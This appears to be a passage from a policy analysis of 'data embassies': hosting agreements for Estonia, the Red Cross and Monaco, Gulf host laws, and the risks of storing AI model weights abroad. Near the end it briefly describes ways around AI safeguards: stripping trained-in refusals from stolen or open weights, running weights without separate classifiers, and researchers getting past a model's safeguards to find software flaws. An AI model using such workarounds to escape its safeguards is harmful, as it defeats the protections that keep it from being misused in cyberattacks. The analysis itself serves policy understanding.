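A Luxembourg court would not have to follow a British judgment, but the reasoning may help settle two doubts about the Estonian agreement. The first is whether Luxembourg must protect Estonia's data from outsiders, which the agreement does not expressly require. Article 24 of the Vienna Convention doesn't expressly require such protection for embassy archives either, but Lord Sumption pointed out that the International Court found Iran in breach of Article 24 for failing to stop the militants.

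The other doubt is about leaked copies. The judgment is less helpful to Estonia on this point, because the British government lost partly for lack of proof of where the copy came from.

### Orders that bypass the host

Suppose American prosecutors want files that the Red Cross keeps with a cloud company in Luxembourg. Traditionally, they would ask Luxembourg's government, which would get the files from the company and pass them on. This is slow, but an official there has a chance to notice that the files are inviolable and refuse.

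The US Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act of 2018 allows the United States to make agreements that skip this step. Under such an agreement, one country's authorities can send an order directly to a company in the other. The United States signed one with Britain in 2019 and another with Australia in 2021.

The Red Cross's data would still be inviolable, but perhaps nobody would object in time. Raab-Gray and Marelli note that the official who sends the order may not know about the organisation's privileges, and that the law may forbid the company to tell its customer. Even if the Red Cross found out, some laws allow a challenge only if the order breaches the agreement between the two countries.

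Article 10 therefore requires Luxembourg to state, in any such agreement it makes, that the Red Cross's data are excluded. This is useful because the company and the foreign authorities could both see the exclusion in the text. But it applies to agreements that Luxembourg itself makes, and might not cover one the EU made on behalf of its members.

Another part of the CLOUD Act, which Luxembourg cannot disable, requires companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if the data are stored abroad. An American court could therefore order an American cloud company to produce files from its servers in Luxembourg without any agreement between the two countries. If the Red Cross had encrypted the files and kept the keys, the company could hand them over only in unreadable form.

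Estonia's server room in Luxembourg is not very exposed to such orders, because Estonia owns the machines and no cloud company holds the data. Estonia's newer copies on Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services are more exposed, especially those that run live services. The 2017 agreement has no equivalent of Article 10.

### Warnings, but no promise to stop an attack

Under Article 11, Luxembourg must warn the Red Cross about new cyber threats that could affect its systems in Luxembourg. If Luxembourg learns that an attack is coming or under way, it must tell the Red Cross "without undue delay", and afterwards it must share the information it has about the attack. These warnings are valuable because a government may see an attack before the victim does, but the article does not require Luxembourg to look for threats.

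Article 11 also leaves open whether Luxembourg must try to stop an attack. Such a duty may follow from inviolability in general. The UN maintains that host countries must protect international organisations from digital attacks, and the Tallinn Manual's experts thought that a host must take steps against cyber operations targeting an embassy. Neither source establishes which steps are enough. Blocking suspicious traffic seems a reasonable minimum, but hacking back would be much more controversial.

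Raab-Gray and Marelli explain that the Red Cross was cautious because relying too heavily on one government's cyber defences might make it look less neutral. If Luxembourg retaliated against a country for a cyberattack on the Red Cross, that country might deny the Red Cross access to people who need help. Estonia is a NATO member and has no neutrality to protect, so it could reasonably ask Luxembourg for more active help than the Red Cross wanted.

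The two sides also left the procedure for sharing information to a later agreement. In October 2025 the Red Cross's Luxembourg office signed a cooperation agreement with the Luxembourg House of Cybersecurity that includes threat analysis, according to Chronicle.lu (2025). The subjects partly overlap, but Article 11 seems to call for an agreement with the Luxembourg state itself.

In some respects the Red Cross has a worse deal than Estonia. Luxembourg can end the agreement with six months' notice, which would leave little time to move a data centre. The arbitration clause is also weaker. Each side names one arbitrator, with no deadline, and the president of the International Court of Justice can appoint only the third. If Luxembourg refused to name its arbitrator, the Red Cross could not use the clause to get the tribunal started. Under the Estonian agreement, the president can fill any empty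 seat after three months.

### Monaco's version

Monaco signed its agreement in July 2021, before the Red Cross signed its own, and Luxembourg's parliament approved Monaco's on 9 November 2022, according to DLA Piper's *New Monaco data embassy in Luxembourg* (2022). The Gouvernement Princier de Monaco announced an "e-Embassy" in *The Principality and the Grand Duchy Linked by a New Bilateral Agreement* (2021). Luxembourg's bill, in the Chambre des Députés file, states that the data centre is not an embassy in law or in diplomacy, as the government had also said about Estonia's.

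In its *Projet de loi portant approbation de l'Accord entre le Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2022), Luxembourg's Council of State (Conseil d'État) found Monaco's agreement similar to Estonia's but much more detailed on some points. That seems right. The preamble repeats that the Vienna Convention is insufficient and that the agreement is in its spirit. The protected equipment must still belong to the depositing state, and individuals still get no immunity. Monaco's text would therefore do little for a state that wanted to rent its servers or protect its contractors.

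Monaco's agreement has better rules on access than Estonia's. The Estonian agreement keeps out Luxembourg officials but leaves some doubt about whether it also keeps out a technician who works for the data centre. Monaco's agreement lists who may enter, which is limited to Monaco's official representatives, people it has authorised and members of its judicial authorities. Luxembourg must take appropriate measures to keep everyone else out, including foreign officials, and may not obstruct the people on the list.

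The competent authorities of Monaco and Luxembourg also agree on the level of physical protection, instead of tying it to Luxembourg's own level. In an emergency, Luxembourg may presume Monaco's consent to enter if the premises need immediate protection. The Estonian clause refers to a danger to safety, so Monaco's wording would more easily cover a leaking pipe that threatened only the servers.

Monaco's judicial authorities have a right of entry that the Estonian text does not include. A magistrate investigating a fraud in Monaco could go to the server room and examine the records there. The clause gives the magistrate access to the room but no power to question or arrest anyone in Luxembourg.

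## Host laws and "digital embassies" for AI

Estonia sought a host and negotiated a treaty with Luxembourg. In the Gulf, the hosts, which Nighat calls "sovereignty-sellers", have taken the initiative. Bahrain adopted a law in 2018 that foreign governments and companies can use once Bahrain's cabinet has put their country on a list. Saudi Arabia published a more ambitious draft law in 2025. In January 2026, G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, began offering governments "Digital Embassies" in which they could run AI systems.

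A host country that offers legal protection to many customers through its own statute can change the terms alone, which neither party to a treaty can do. The Saudi draft law divides protected data centres, or parts of them, into three kinds of "hub".

| | Who can be protected | Whose law governs the data | Who can end the protection | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg's treaty with Estonia | Estonia | Mainly Estonia's | Either government | 24 months |
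| Bahrain's 2018 law | Governments and companies from listed states | The customer's home state's | Bahrain's cabinet | 120 days |
| Saudi draft, private hub | Foreign governments | The foreign state's | The Saudi cabinet | Probably as agreed with the foreign state |
| Saudi draft, extended hub | Foreign operators whose governments vouch for them | The foreign state's | The Saudi cabinet | Probably as agreed with the foreign state |
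| Saudi draft, virtual hub | Customers of an approved provider | The customer's home state's | The Saudi cabinet | 120 days, or longer if the notice allows |
| G42's Digital Embassies | Governments | The client state's | Not public | Not public |

### Bahrain lets foreign courts in

The stated purpose of Bahrain's *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* is to encourage foreigners to use Bahraini cloud services and invest in them. Section 3 gives the courts and authorities of a customer's home state exclusive jurisdiction over "customer content". Those courts and authorities can order the cloud provider to disclose, preserve or give access to the content. The provider must send Bahrain's attorney general a copy of the order. If the order is final and the foreign court asks for help, the Bahraini authorities must enforce it.

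Luxembourg agreed not to enter Estonia's data embassy. Bahrain's decree lets another state's courts exercise jurisdiction over data held in Bahraini data centres, and commits Bahrain to helping them. Because that jurisdiction is exclusive, Bahrain's own police should have no power to demand a customer's files on their own initiative. But the decree does not make the building inviolable, give the machines or engineers immunity, or require Bahrain to protect any of them. If a creditor of the cloud company had its servers seized, a foreign government ministry with files on them would have to argue that taking a disk amounts to exercising jurisdiction over its contents, whereas Estonia could cite Article 5 of its agreement with Luxembourg.

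The decree doesn't mention AI but would probably cover it. Customer content includes software, data and any results that the customer computes with the service, so a model's weights and answers should qualify. A government that wanted a locked room with its own servers, as Estonia has, might not qualify, because the decree covers cloud services offered to the public and defines cloud computing as access to a shared pool of computing resources.

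The law had no effect for some time because the cabinet has to designate both the data centres and the foreign states, and by March 2020 it had designated none, according to the law firm Al Tamimi's *Diplomatic immunity for data*. Italy later received "sovereignty" over its subscribers' data during a visit by its prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, according to *Italian Republic Granted Sovereignty Over Data in Bahrain-based Cloud Computing Centers* (2025), from Bahrain's Information & eGovernment Authority (iGA). Malaysia received the same when Bahrain's crown prince visited, according to TradeArabia's *Malaysia granted sovereignty over Bahrain cloud subscriber data*. Cyprus received it through a memorandum between foreign ministers, according to the iGA's *Bahrain and Cyprus Sign Data Sovereignty Initiative*. Swiss law can also govern data in Bahrain, according to the World Economic Forum's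 *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain & Company.

Bermuda followed in February 2026, again during an official visit, according to the iGA's *Granting Bermuda Data Sovereignty over its Data in Bahrain’s Cloud Computing Centers* (2026). Bermuda is a British territory, not a state, but the decree also covers territories that have their own laws.

"Sovereignty" overstates what these countries received, because they have jurisdiction over their customers' content only as long as the cabinet keeps them on the list. The cabinet can remove a country by publishing a regulation, without giving a reason. The decree then continues to apply for 120 days, about a sixth of the notice that Estonia would get from Luxembourg. The decree has no arbitration clause, and a later decree could presumably shorten or abolish the 120-day period. Section 5 preserves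 any stronger protection in an international agreement, so a government with sensitive data would do well to negotiate a treaty too. The memorandum with Cyprus may not be enough, because governments often sign memorandums when they do not want to be legally bound.

Copying a model with a trillion weights to another site would take a little over two hours at one gigabit a second, well within the 120 days. But finding another protected site with enough specialised processors to run it could easily take longer than 120 days.

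### Saudi Arabia's three hubs

In January 2025 the Saudi finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the kingdom was working on rules for data embassies, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. The Saudi communications regulator took comments on a draft Global AI Hub Law from 14 April to 14 May, in a consultation announced on its website (2025). O'Connell's *KSA* points out that AI appears only in the draft law's title. The text refers to "advanced technologies", a term that covers most of what a data centre does.

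The title may reflect the kingdom's desire at the time for American AI chips. Computer Weekly reported that analysts and industry insiders expected the law to help Saudi Arabia get chips that American export controls had kept from it. A foreign operator running its own computers under its own country's law might worry American officials less than a Saudi operator would. The United States dropped those controls before the law had passed, and Nvidia agreed to ship 18,000 chips to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. If the analysts were right, Saudi Arabia had a reason to host foreign operators that Luxembourg did not have when it agreed to host Estonia's data.

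Saudi Arabia's Hub Law does not seem to have passed. In January 2026, Bahrain's finance minister said his country was still the only one with such a law, according to Arab News' *Bahrain still the only country with a 'Data Embassy' law*. *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy*, a July 2026 survey by the consultancy DGA Group, lists nine new Saudi rules and drafts on AI and data, but not the Hub Law. Nighat still called it a draft in late August.

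A private hub is the closest equivalent to Estonia's room in Luxembourg. Only a foreign government could use it, under a bilateral agreement that would set the immunities of its "staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. Luxembourg gave Estonia no immunity for staff, so the Saudi offer is better on this point. It may be worse on entry. According to O'Connell, Saudi officials could enter a private hub only for a fire or a national emergency, but a government can usually decide for itself what counts as a national emergency.

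In an extended hub, a foreign company would run the data centre under its own country's law. That country's government would have to sign an agreement with Saudi Arabia and guarantee that the company follows the rules. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* finds it unclear whether immunities would apply in extended hubs, and finds none in virtual hubs.

A virtual hub resembles the Bahraini scheme. A service provider would designate the law of the country where its customer is domiciled or incorporated, and that country's courts would have exclusive jurisdiction over the content. But the Saudi authorities could still act if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content might be "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state". Suppose Estonia used a virtual hub to run a model that detects Russian troop movements in satellite images, and Russia complained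 to Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia could treat the complaint as grounds to intervene without breaking its own law, whereas the 2017 agreement does not let Luxembourg intervene on such grounds.

The Saudi cabinet, or a body it chooses, could end any arrangement to protect the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations ended. Law firms' summaries differ on the timing. Pinsent Masons gives 120 days or longer for hubs in general, while Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* says this period applies to virtual hubs and the bilateral agreement sets the period for the other two types. Reed Smith also distinguishes by type of hub, so Mondaq's reading is probably right. If so, a government negotiating a private hub should be able to ask for 24 months.

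Real embassies stay protected after diplomatic relations end because that is when they are most at risk. Under the Saudi draft, a break in relations would instead lead to the end of a digital embassy's protection and start a deadline for moving out.

### G42 sells law and machines together

G42 announced its Digital Embassies together with Greenshield, a set of technical controls that its subsidiary Core42 operates. According to Computer Weekly's *G42 introduces Digital Embassies framework for sovereign AI*, agreements between governments would keep a client's data under the client's law wherever the machines are. Greenshield would enforce the client's rules, such as who may log in and how the system handles data. G42 is aiming the offer at governments that want to use AI before they can build their own data centres. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates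 (UAE), spoke in favour of it, so the company evidently has its government's support.

The legal part is harder to deliver than the technical part. Core42 has AI clusters in North America, Europe and the UAE. An agreement between Kenya and the UAE, for example, would bind the UAE, but it would not restrain the police in North America if Core42 moved Kenya's workload to a cluster there. Every state with a cluster would have to make its own promise. G42 seems to accept this, since workloads are supposed to run only in "agreed" environments. At the launch, G42 was still in talks with partner nations, and no signed agreement appears to be public.

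Even with a good agreement, a client could lose the service in other ways. G42 could end its contract. The offer also relies partly on Microsoft's cloud, so Microsoft could withdraw, or the American government could restrict what Microsoft supplies. An agreement between Kenya and the UAE would not bind Microsoft or the American government.

Running a model in a distant country adds little delay. The UAE plans a five-gigawatt AI campus meant to serve about half the world's population, within 3,200 kilometres, with a delay of less than 60 milliseconds. This is plausible, because light in a glass fibre needs about 32 milliseconds to travel that distance and back. An official who waits several seconds for a model to write an answer will not notice such a delay, although a cut cable would stop the answers.

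### When the owner is a company

The Luxembourg parliamentary committee that examined the Estonian bill in October 2017 also mentioned private companies, which, according to its minutes, cannot have this immunity. The minutes print "unité" (unity), apparently a mistake for "immunité" (immunity). A company that wanted its servers in Luxembourg to be inviolable could not argue, as the Red Cross could, that it should be treated like an intergovernmental organisation.

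There is a good reason to refuse companies this immunity. A company that could rent it might put its most valuable assets, which for an AI developer might well be the weights, beyond its creditors' reach before going bankrupt. States and international organisations already have some immunity, so Luxembourg was extending a protection that Estonia partly had.

Bahrain's decree covers any "public or private juridical person" from a listed state. It can include companies because it leaves their content within reach of some courts. A creditor of a Malaysian company can still go to a Malaysian court, which can order the cloud provider in Bahrain to give access to the files. Companies seem to be the main intended users, since the official notices usually refer to subscribers. Bahrain's grant to Saudi Arabia concerned data held by Saudi companies, according to The Daily Tribune's *Saudi Arabia given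 sovereignty over subscriber data*.

Under Bahrain's law, which country has jurisdiction over a model's weights depends on who signs the cloud contract. Suppose Malaysia's health ministry uses a model made by an American company, a copy of the weights sits in a Bahraini data centre, and Bahrain has listed both countries. If the American company is the cloud customer and lets the ministry use the model, American courts and authorities have exclusive jurisdiction over the weights. An American order to block the ministry's access would bind the cloud provider under Bahraini law, and Bahrain's authorities might have to help enforce it.

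If the ministry is the customer and uploads the weights itself, the decree treats them as the ministry's content, whoever owns them. Malaysian courts then have exclusive jurisdiction over them, and an American order has no standing in Bahrain. The ministry would be much better off, but only if the developer had let it have the file. If the cloud provider were also American, it would still have to obey American law at home, whatever the decree said.

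A host law that is open to companies does not necessarily help a government that depends on one of them. It may strengthen the developer's state by giving its courts an office in the host country that enforces their orders. The Saudi virtual hub would raise the same question, since it also ties the applicable law to the customer's home country. An extended hub would go further, because the operator's government would be a party to the arrangement.

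### Two frameworks for AI workloads

In January 2026 the World Economic Forum held a session in Davos to launch work on common rules for digital embassies. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, and a Swiss state secretary, Alexandre Fasel, took part. According to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI*, the discussion centred on something like a "Vienna Convention for digital embassies". On 11 May the Forum published something more modest, a framework that governments can use as a starting point for negotiations. The Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments, followed on 28 May with *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026).

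The Forum's framework has five parts: political commitment, a legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operational rules. It treats a treaty and a host statute as alternative legal bases. A treaty gives strong, diplomatic-style protection, but a host can enact a statute faster. The framework's account of Bahrain is slightly inaccurate, since it mentions case-by-case approvals by individual providers, whereas under the decree the cabinet designates states and data centres.

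Several of the Forum's technical recommendations go beyond the 2017 agreement. It recommends that the depositing state be allowed to encrypt its data end to end without giving intermediaries a key. Sensitive workloads should run on separate systems, with processors that keep their memory encrypted. Independent auditors should check the site, and AI systems should undergo safety evaluations that match the sensitivity of the work. The Forum also suggests protecting foreign users for a set period when demand in the host country surges. This protection matters more for AI than for backups, because a host short of processors would be tempted to serve its own hospitals first and could do so without entering a protected room.

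The Tony Blair Institute sorts digital embassy arrangements into four tiers. The first is backup, the second is running systems from abroad, the third is continuing to serve citizens after the state's normal administration has broken down, and the fourth is access to cloud services, computing power or AI that the state cannot supply at home. Estonia built its data embassy for the first tier and wants to extend it to the second and third. A foreign AI model belongs in the fourth, where the institute names provider dependence, export controls and lock-in as the main risks. It concedes that a host's legal guarantees may not fully protect against embargoes or a provider cutting off access.

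The institute wants states to keep certain powers whatever they move abroad, including control of the encryption keys and of who may log in. It also wants them to decide in advance who can order a switch to the foreign site, and to rehearse for sanctions and war as well as technical faults. Estonia could benefit from that advice now, given what its auditors found in August.

Neither framework deals with who keeps a model's weights. The Forum's framework covers "data and workloads", and the institute's paper mentions "model governance" and "platform rules" only in passing. The omission undermines one of their best recommendations, that a state should be able to leave a host or a provider and take its systems elsewhere. A ministry can move its records and software, but software that sends questions to a closed model will work at the new site only if the developer also offers the model there.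 Neither paper explains how a state would get a copy of the weights, or whether it could keep one after a contract ended.

This may have something to do with who wrote them. Four of the six lead authors of the Forum's paper work for Bain. Its listed contributors include executives of G42, Amazon Web Services, Palantir and the cloud company CoreWeave, as well as the head of a Forum-affiliated centre in Saudi Arabia. The list also includes academics and the co-founder of Hugging Face, which distributes open models. This group knows how data centres work, but many of its members would rather sell a government access to AI than help it manage without them.

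The Tony Blair Institute's paper names no authors. The institute's largest donor has been Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, which sells cloud services to governments. The paper says that large technology companies "will often be essential" and warns against assuming that domestic or regional providers are safer. These views may well be correct, but they are also convenient for Oracle. The institute is frank about the idea's weaknesses, though, including that nobody knows how many governments want to move critical systems abroad or whether hosting them would be profitable.

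### American chips in a neutral country

Nighat's main objection is that the new hosts depend on the same companies their customers want to be independent of. Saudi Arabia's plans depend on deals with Nvidia, Google and Oracle, so a protected hub there would run on American chips and cloud software. Nighat borrows the term "sovereignty-as-a-service" from Grohmann and Costa Barbosa, who use it to describe how large technology companies repackage sovereignty as a product and supply it on their own terms. Estonia's system also depends on foreign suppliers, but Estonia at least owns its servers in Luxembourg.

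The Tony Blair Institute replies that most states can't afford self-sufficiency, so they should choose their dependencies carefully and spread them. This is true of most states, and the Forum's figures support it. More than 90 per cent of advanced AI processors come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, and Nvidia dominates their design. But using several companies helps only if they can't all fail for the same reason. A government that divides its AI systems between Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle is protected if one of them goes bankrupt, but not if the United States bans exports, because the ban would apply to all three.

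A second objection is that protection becomes a commodity. According to Nighat, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia are betting that countries will pay for neutral ground as the world fragments. A host that lives from selling protection has at least as much reason as Luxembourg to guard its reputation, but some clients matter more to it than others. A host with twenty client states could disappoint Bermuda to please a much larger partner, and the other small clients might conclude only that they should be careful.

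A host can also apply pressure without breaking any promise. The Tony Blair Institute mentions tariffs, regulatory delays and compliance checks, which could make a foreign system slower or more expensive during a trade dispute. An inviolability clause would not prevent this, and a tribunal would have trouble telling whether a slow inspection was hostile.

Nighat also doubts that the Estonian model would work well elsewhere. Estonia had spent decades digitising its administration, Luxembourg was politically stable, and both belonged to the EU, whose law backed their bilateral agreement. India has been exploring an arrangement with the UAE, and Singapore has discussed a presence in GIFT City, a financial centre in the Indian state of Gujarat. Neither pair shares a court or parliament that could put pressure on the host, and each agreement would depend on trust lasting for decades.

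The Tony Blair Institute suggests starting inside existing alliances such as NATO or the EU, and considering two-way arrangements in which each state hosts the other's data. Two-way hosting is promising because both states would have something to lose. But alliances already help the states that have them, and the governments most likely to buy protection from a Gulf host are those without a rich, friendly neighbour that would provide it for less.

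### Drones are not bound by a host's promise

In March 2026, drones struck Amazon Web Services data centres in the Gulf during the Iran war. Nighat writes that airports stopped, a stock market closed and businesses stalled. The Tony Blair Institute, citing a BBC report, also describes attacks with drones and other munitions that significantly damaged and disrupted data centres across the Middle East.

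A host's promise could not have prevented this, because the state firing drones at the building had made no such promise. The laws of war already restricted attacks on civilian buildings, and the strikes happened anyway. A data centre that holds several governments' systems might also be a more tempting target than an ordinary one, since a single hit would harm all of them.

States know how to respond to an attack on a physical embassy, as the Tony Blair Institute observes, but they have no agreed response to an attack on servers held for another state. A host cannot assume that its defence agreements cover foreign systems on its soil, and a depositing state's allies may have no duty to defend the host. Estonia and Luxembourg could both turn to NATO if a drone hit an Estonian server in Luxembourg, but Malaysia could probably only lodge a diplomatic protest if one hit a Malaysian server in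 Bahrain.

Keeping everything at home is not obviously safer. Russia aimed missiles at Ukrainian government data centres at the start of its full-scale invasion, and a fire with no enemy involvement destroyed a lot of data at a government data centre in South Korea. Storing copies of a model in several countries costs little, even if it has a trillion weights. Putting processors that can run the model in each country would cost far more, and a state that could afford only one set would have to choose which country to put it in.

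## How model weights differ from state registers

A state that wanted to store a model abroad could train its own, download an open model (such as Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral published in October 2026), or persuade the developer of a closed model to license it a copy. The 2017 agreement would treat any of these models as Estonian data once Estonia stored it in its Luxembourg data embassy, but the three kinds differ in most other important ways.

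| | State registers | The state's own model | An open model | A licensed copy of a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The state | The state | The developer, which lets others use it | The developer |
| Would the host want it? | Hardly | Sometimes | It can download its own | Quite possibly |
| Harm if someone copies it | Citizens lose privacy | Depends on what the model learned | Almost none | Severe and permanent |
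| Machines needed to use it | Ordinary servers | AI chips | AI chips | AI chips |
| Who updates it | The state | The state | The developer, while it keeps publishing | The developer, while it keeps supplying |

### Getting hold of the file

Only a state that trains its own model is in the position Estonia was in with its registers, and training a leading model is expensive. According to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, Mistral used 4,000 Nvidia processors for about two months to train Large 4. That is almost 6 million processor-hours, and staff and failed experiments add to the expense. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, conclude that almost no country could become self-sufficient in AI, because a few places dominate the supply of chips, minerals and much else. A small state would probably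 train a modest model of its own, or train an open model further on its own documents.

An open model still has an owner. Franzen reported that Mistral planned to publish Large 4 under a licence it had written itself, so a ministry would have to read the terms before building on the model. But a government that has the file and meets the terms needs nothing more from Mistral to keep running the model. Mistral advertises the model to customers who want to host it themselves, and trained it on every official language of the European Union, including Estonian.

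A licensed copy of a leading closed model is the hardest to get, because developers mostly don't offer one. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues surveyed what large American companies sell to governments that want more control over their AI in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (2026). They counted 18 national initiatives by OpenAI and found that the company sells access to its models rather than ownership. Governments can have the models adapted to their languages and sometimes run in local data centres, but they can't inspect or modify the underlying system.

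The nearest commercial product may be a disconnected cloud, which Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell. The supplier installs its cloud software in a secure facility, local staff with security clearance run it, and it can keep working when the outside connection fails. If the supplier put a closed model on such a system, the weights would be in a building the state controlled. The state might still be unable to read them, move them or keep them after the contract ended, so this would not necessarily be a national copy.

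### What the host could do with it

Luxembourg would gain very little from copying Estonia's registers, and it would risk the reputation that led it to host them. The land register, for example, would show an official who owns property in Estonia. Some of the registers might be more useful to other states.

A closed frontier model would be useful to almost any host. Luxembourg's government could run it for its ministries or give it to the country's companies without paying to train it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a rival that stole a leading model's weights could erase a technological lead that might be years long. Tanner and colleagues list Luxembourg as a leader in human and institutional capacity but not in models, so it would be guarding a kind of model it lacks.

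Luxembourg would probably still honor the agreement, for the same reasons as before. But the temptation to break it would be much greater, and the owner might never notice a breach, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

A host has no reason to steal an open model, since it can download the same file. The risk to a state's own model depends on what the model does and what it was trained on. Few governments would want a model that helps Estonians fill in tax forms. A model trained on intelligence reports would be a more attractive target, because models sometimes memorise passages of their training data and a thief might be able to extract them. The same is true of an open model that a state has trained further on confidential records. Although the original weights are public, the adapted ones need to be kept at least as secret as the records.

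### Extra copies prevent losses and cause leaks

*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a hacker wiped Romania's entire land registry, including the backups, after failing to extort money from the agency that runs it. A week later the agency's websites were still offline, notaries could not record sales and citizens could not get proof of ownership. A copy abroad, beyond the reach of the hacker's stolen login, would have been extremely valuable. Loss is the main danger to a land register, so a spare copy is the obvious remedy.

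Leaking a register can also do permanent harm. If somebody published Estonia's population register, no court could make the addresses secret again. But Estonia would still have a working register, and the thief could not use the copy to register births or sell anyone's house.

A stolen copy of a closed model works as well as the original. The thief can run it indefinitely, and the developer can't recall it or switch it off. Developers train some safeguards into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests, and *AI Security Priorities* notes that a thief could remove these and distribute the altered model. According to Uren, research published in May 2026 showed that removing such safeguards from open models is quick and easy. It would presumably be no harder with stolen ones.

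Other safeguards are separate from the weights. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable has much stronger protections against misuse in cyberattacks, including separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests. Anyone who had only the weights could run them without the classifiers.

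Suppose that each year, every site holding a copy has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed and a 1 per cent chance of leaking, independently of the other sites. With two sites, the chance of losing both copies in the same year is 0.01 per cent, but the chance of at least one leak is almost 2 per cent. If 20 governments each kept a copy, the chance of a leak would be about 18 per cent in one year and 63 per cent over five.

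Keeping an extra copy abroad makes data less likely to be lost but adds a place from which it can be stolen. That is a good trade for a land register but a terrible one for the developer of a closed model, who therefore has a reason to refuse national copies even if a government offers to pay well. RAND, the American research organisation, points out that a company can gather its weights in one place and secure them there, which it cannot do with its engineers' know-how. Each national copy reduces that advantage because the weights then have to be secured in another place too.

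None of this matters much for an open model. The summary of *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) states that "once model weights are published, developers lose control." Large 4's weights, for example, are on Hugging Face, so a thief who took a copy from a server room in Luxembourg would have nothing that isn't also available there.

The state would still need to protect the weights from tampering, since an intruder could alter them so that the model gave subtly wrong answers. The state could detect this by comparing its copy's fingerprint with the published file's. It would also need to protect the questions officials put to the model and the documents they attach, which would be as confidential as ever.

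### Thirteen minutes to copy, and then what?

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. A link running at 10 gigabits per second can transfer it in a little over 13 minutes, and it would fit on a single pocket-sized disk.

To answer many people quickly, though, the whole model has to sit in the fast memory attached to AI chips. If each chip has 192 gigabytes, five chips hold only 960 gigabytes, so the model needs at least six. Each conversation also needs working memory, so an eight-chip server is a more realistic minimum. If that server draws 14 kilowatts and runs constantly, it uses about 120 megawatt-hours of electricity a year. A government with tens of thousands of users would need many such servers.

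Large 4 uses only 49 billion of its trillion parameters to produce each token (a word or part of a word), so it needs much less computation than its size suggests. This saves hardly any memory, because different tokens use different parameters and all of them have to stay loaded.

An ordinary server with enough memory could also run the model, but slowly. If it reads 500 gigabytes a second, it needs about a tenth of a second to read the 49 gigabytes for each token, so it produces at most about ten tokens a second. That is tolerable for one official but too slow for a ministry. A register is far less demanding, since an ordinary server can look up thousands of entries a second.

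AI chips are also harder to replace than ordinary servers, because Nvidia has about 92 per cent of the market, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights. Meinhardt and colleagues describe how American export controls on Nvidia chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. They add that switching to another manufacturer's chips can mean rewriting a lot of software. A state that trained its own model, or downloaded an open one, would therefore still depend on foreign companies and governments for the machines.

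This makes a weights-only backup much less useful than a backup of a register. Nvidia sells complete AI computing sites that customers can have running in as little as 90 days, so a government that waited for a crisis before buying chips would be without its model for at least three months, and probably longer. It would do better to have the chips in place beforehand and use them every day, because AI chips are expensive to leave idle.

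### A stored model falls behind

Estonia updates its own registers without needing anyone abroad to supply anything, so a copy in Luxembourg is out of date only by the time since the last backup.

A stored model will answer a question about Estonian grammar as well in 2030 as on the day it was saved. But it contains no information about later events unless someone supplies it, and newer models overtake it. Developers also keep improving models after first releasing them. Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks between the public preview and the release of the weights, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). A government that had somehow saved the preview would have had an outdated model within a month.

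If the developer stopped sending new versions, a licensed copy of a closed model could lose its advantage over open models within months. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure. If that gap stays the same, an open model will match today's best closed model in four to seven months, and a government cut off from its supplier could then download the open model and be no worse off than with its stored copy.

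On this estimate, a licensed copy would mainly cover about half a year, which may still be worth paying for. If a hospital system relies on a particular model, its staff must test any replacement before using it, and going half a year without any model would be far worse than using an ageing one.

The estimate also assumes that developers will keep publishing strong open models, which is uncertain. Uren expects the supply to shrink because the Chinese government is reportedly considering export restrictions on new open models and American officials have threatened sanctions against Chinese developers. A cautious government might therefore download each good open model as it appears. Storing fifty of them, at a terabyte each, would cost less than one AI server.

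### The letter of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter about them from the US Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone and later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

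The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and make it find flaws in software. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could find the same flaws, but it built a new classifier to block the technique. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still working with the government at that point on access to Mythos for its foreign partners.

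A government that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access to it for almost three weeks because the developer's home state stopped the service with a single letter. Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the model, and no war had damaged the cables. Neither Luxembourg nor any other host country could have done anything about it.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

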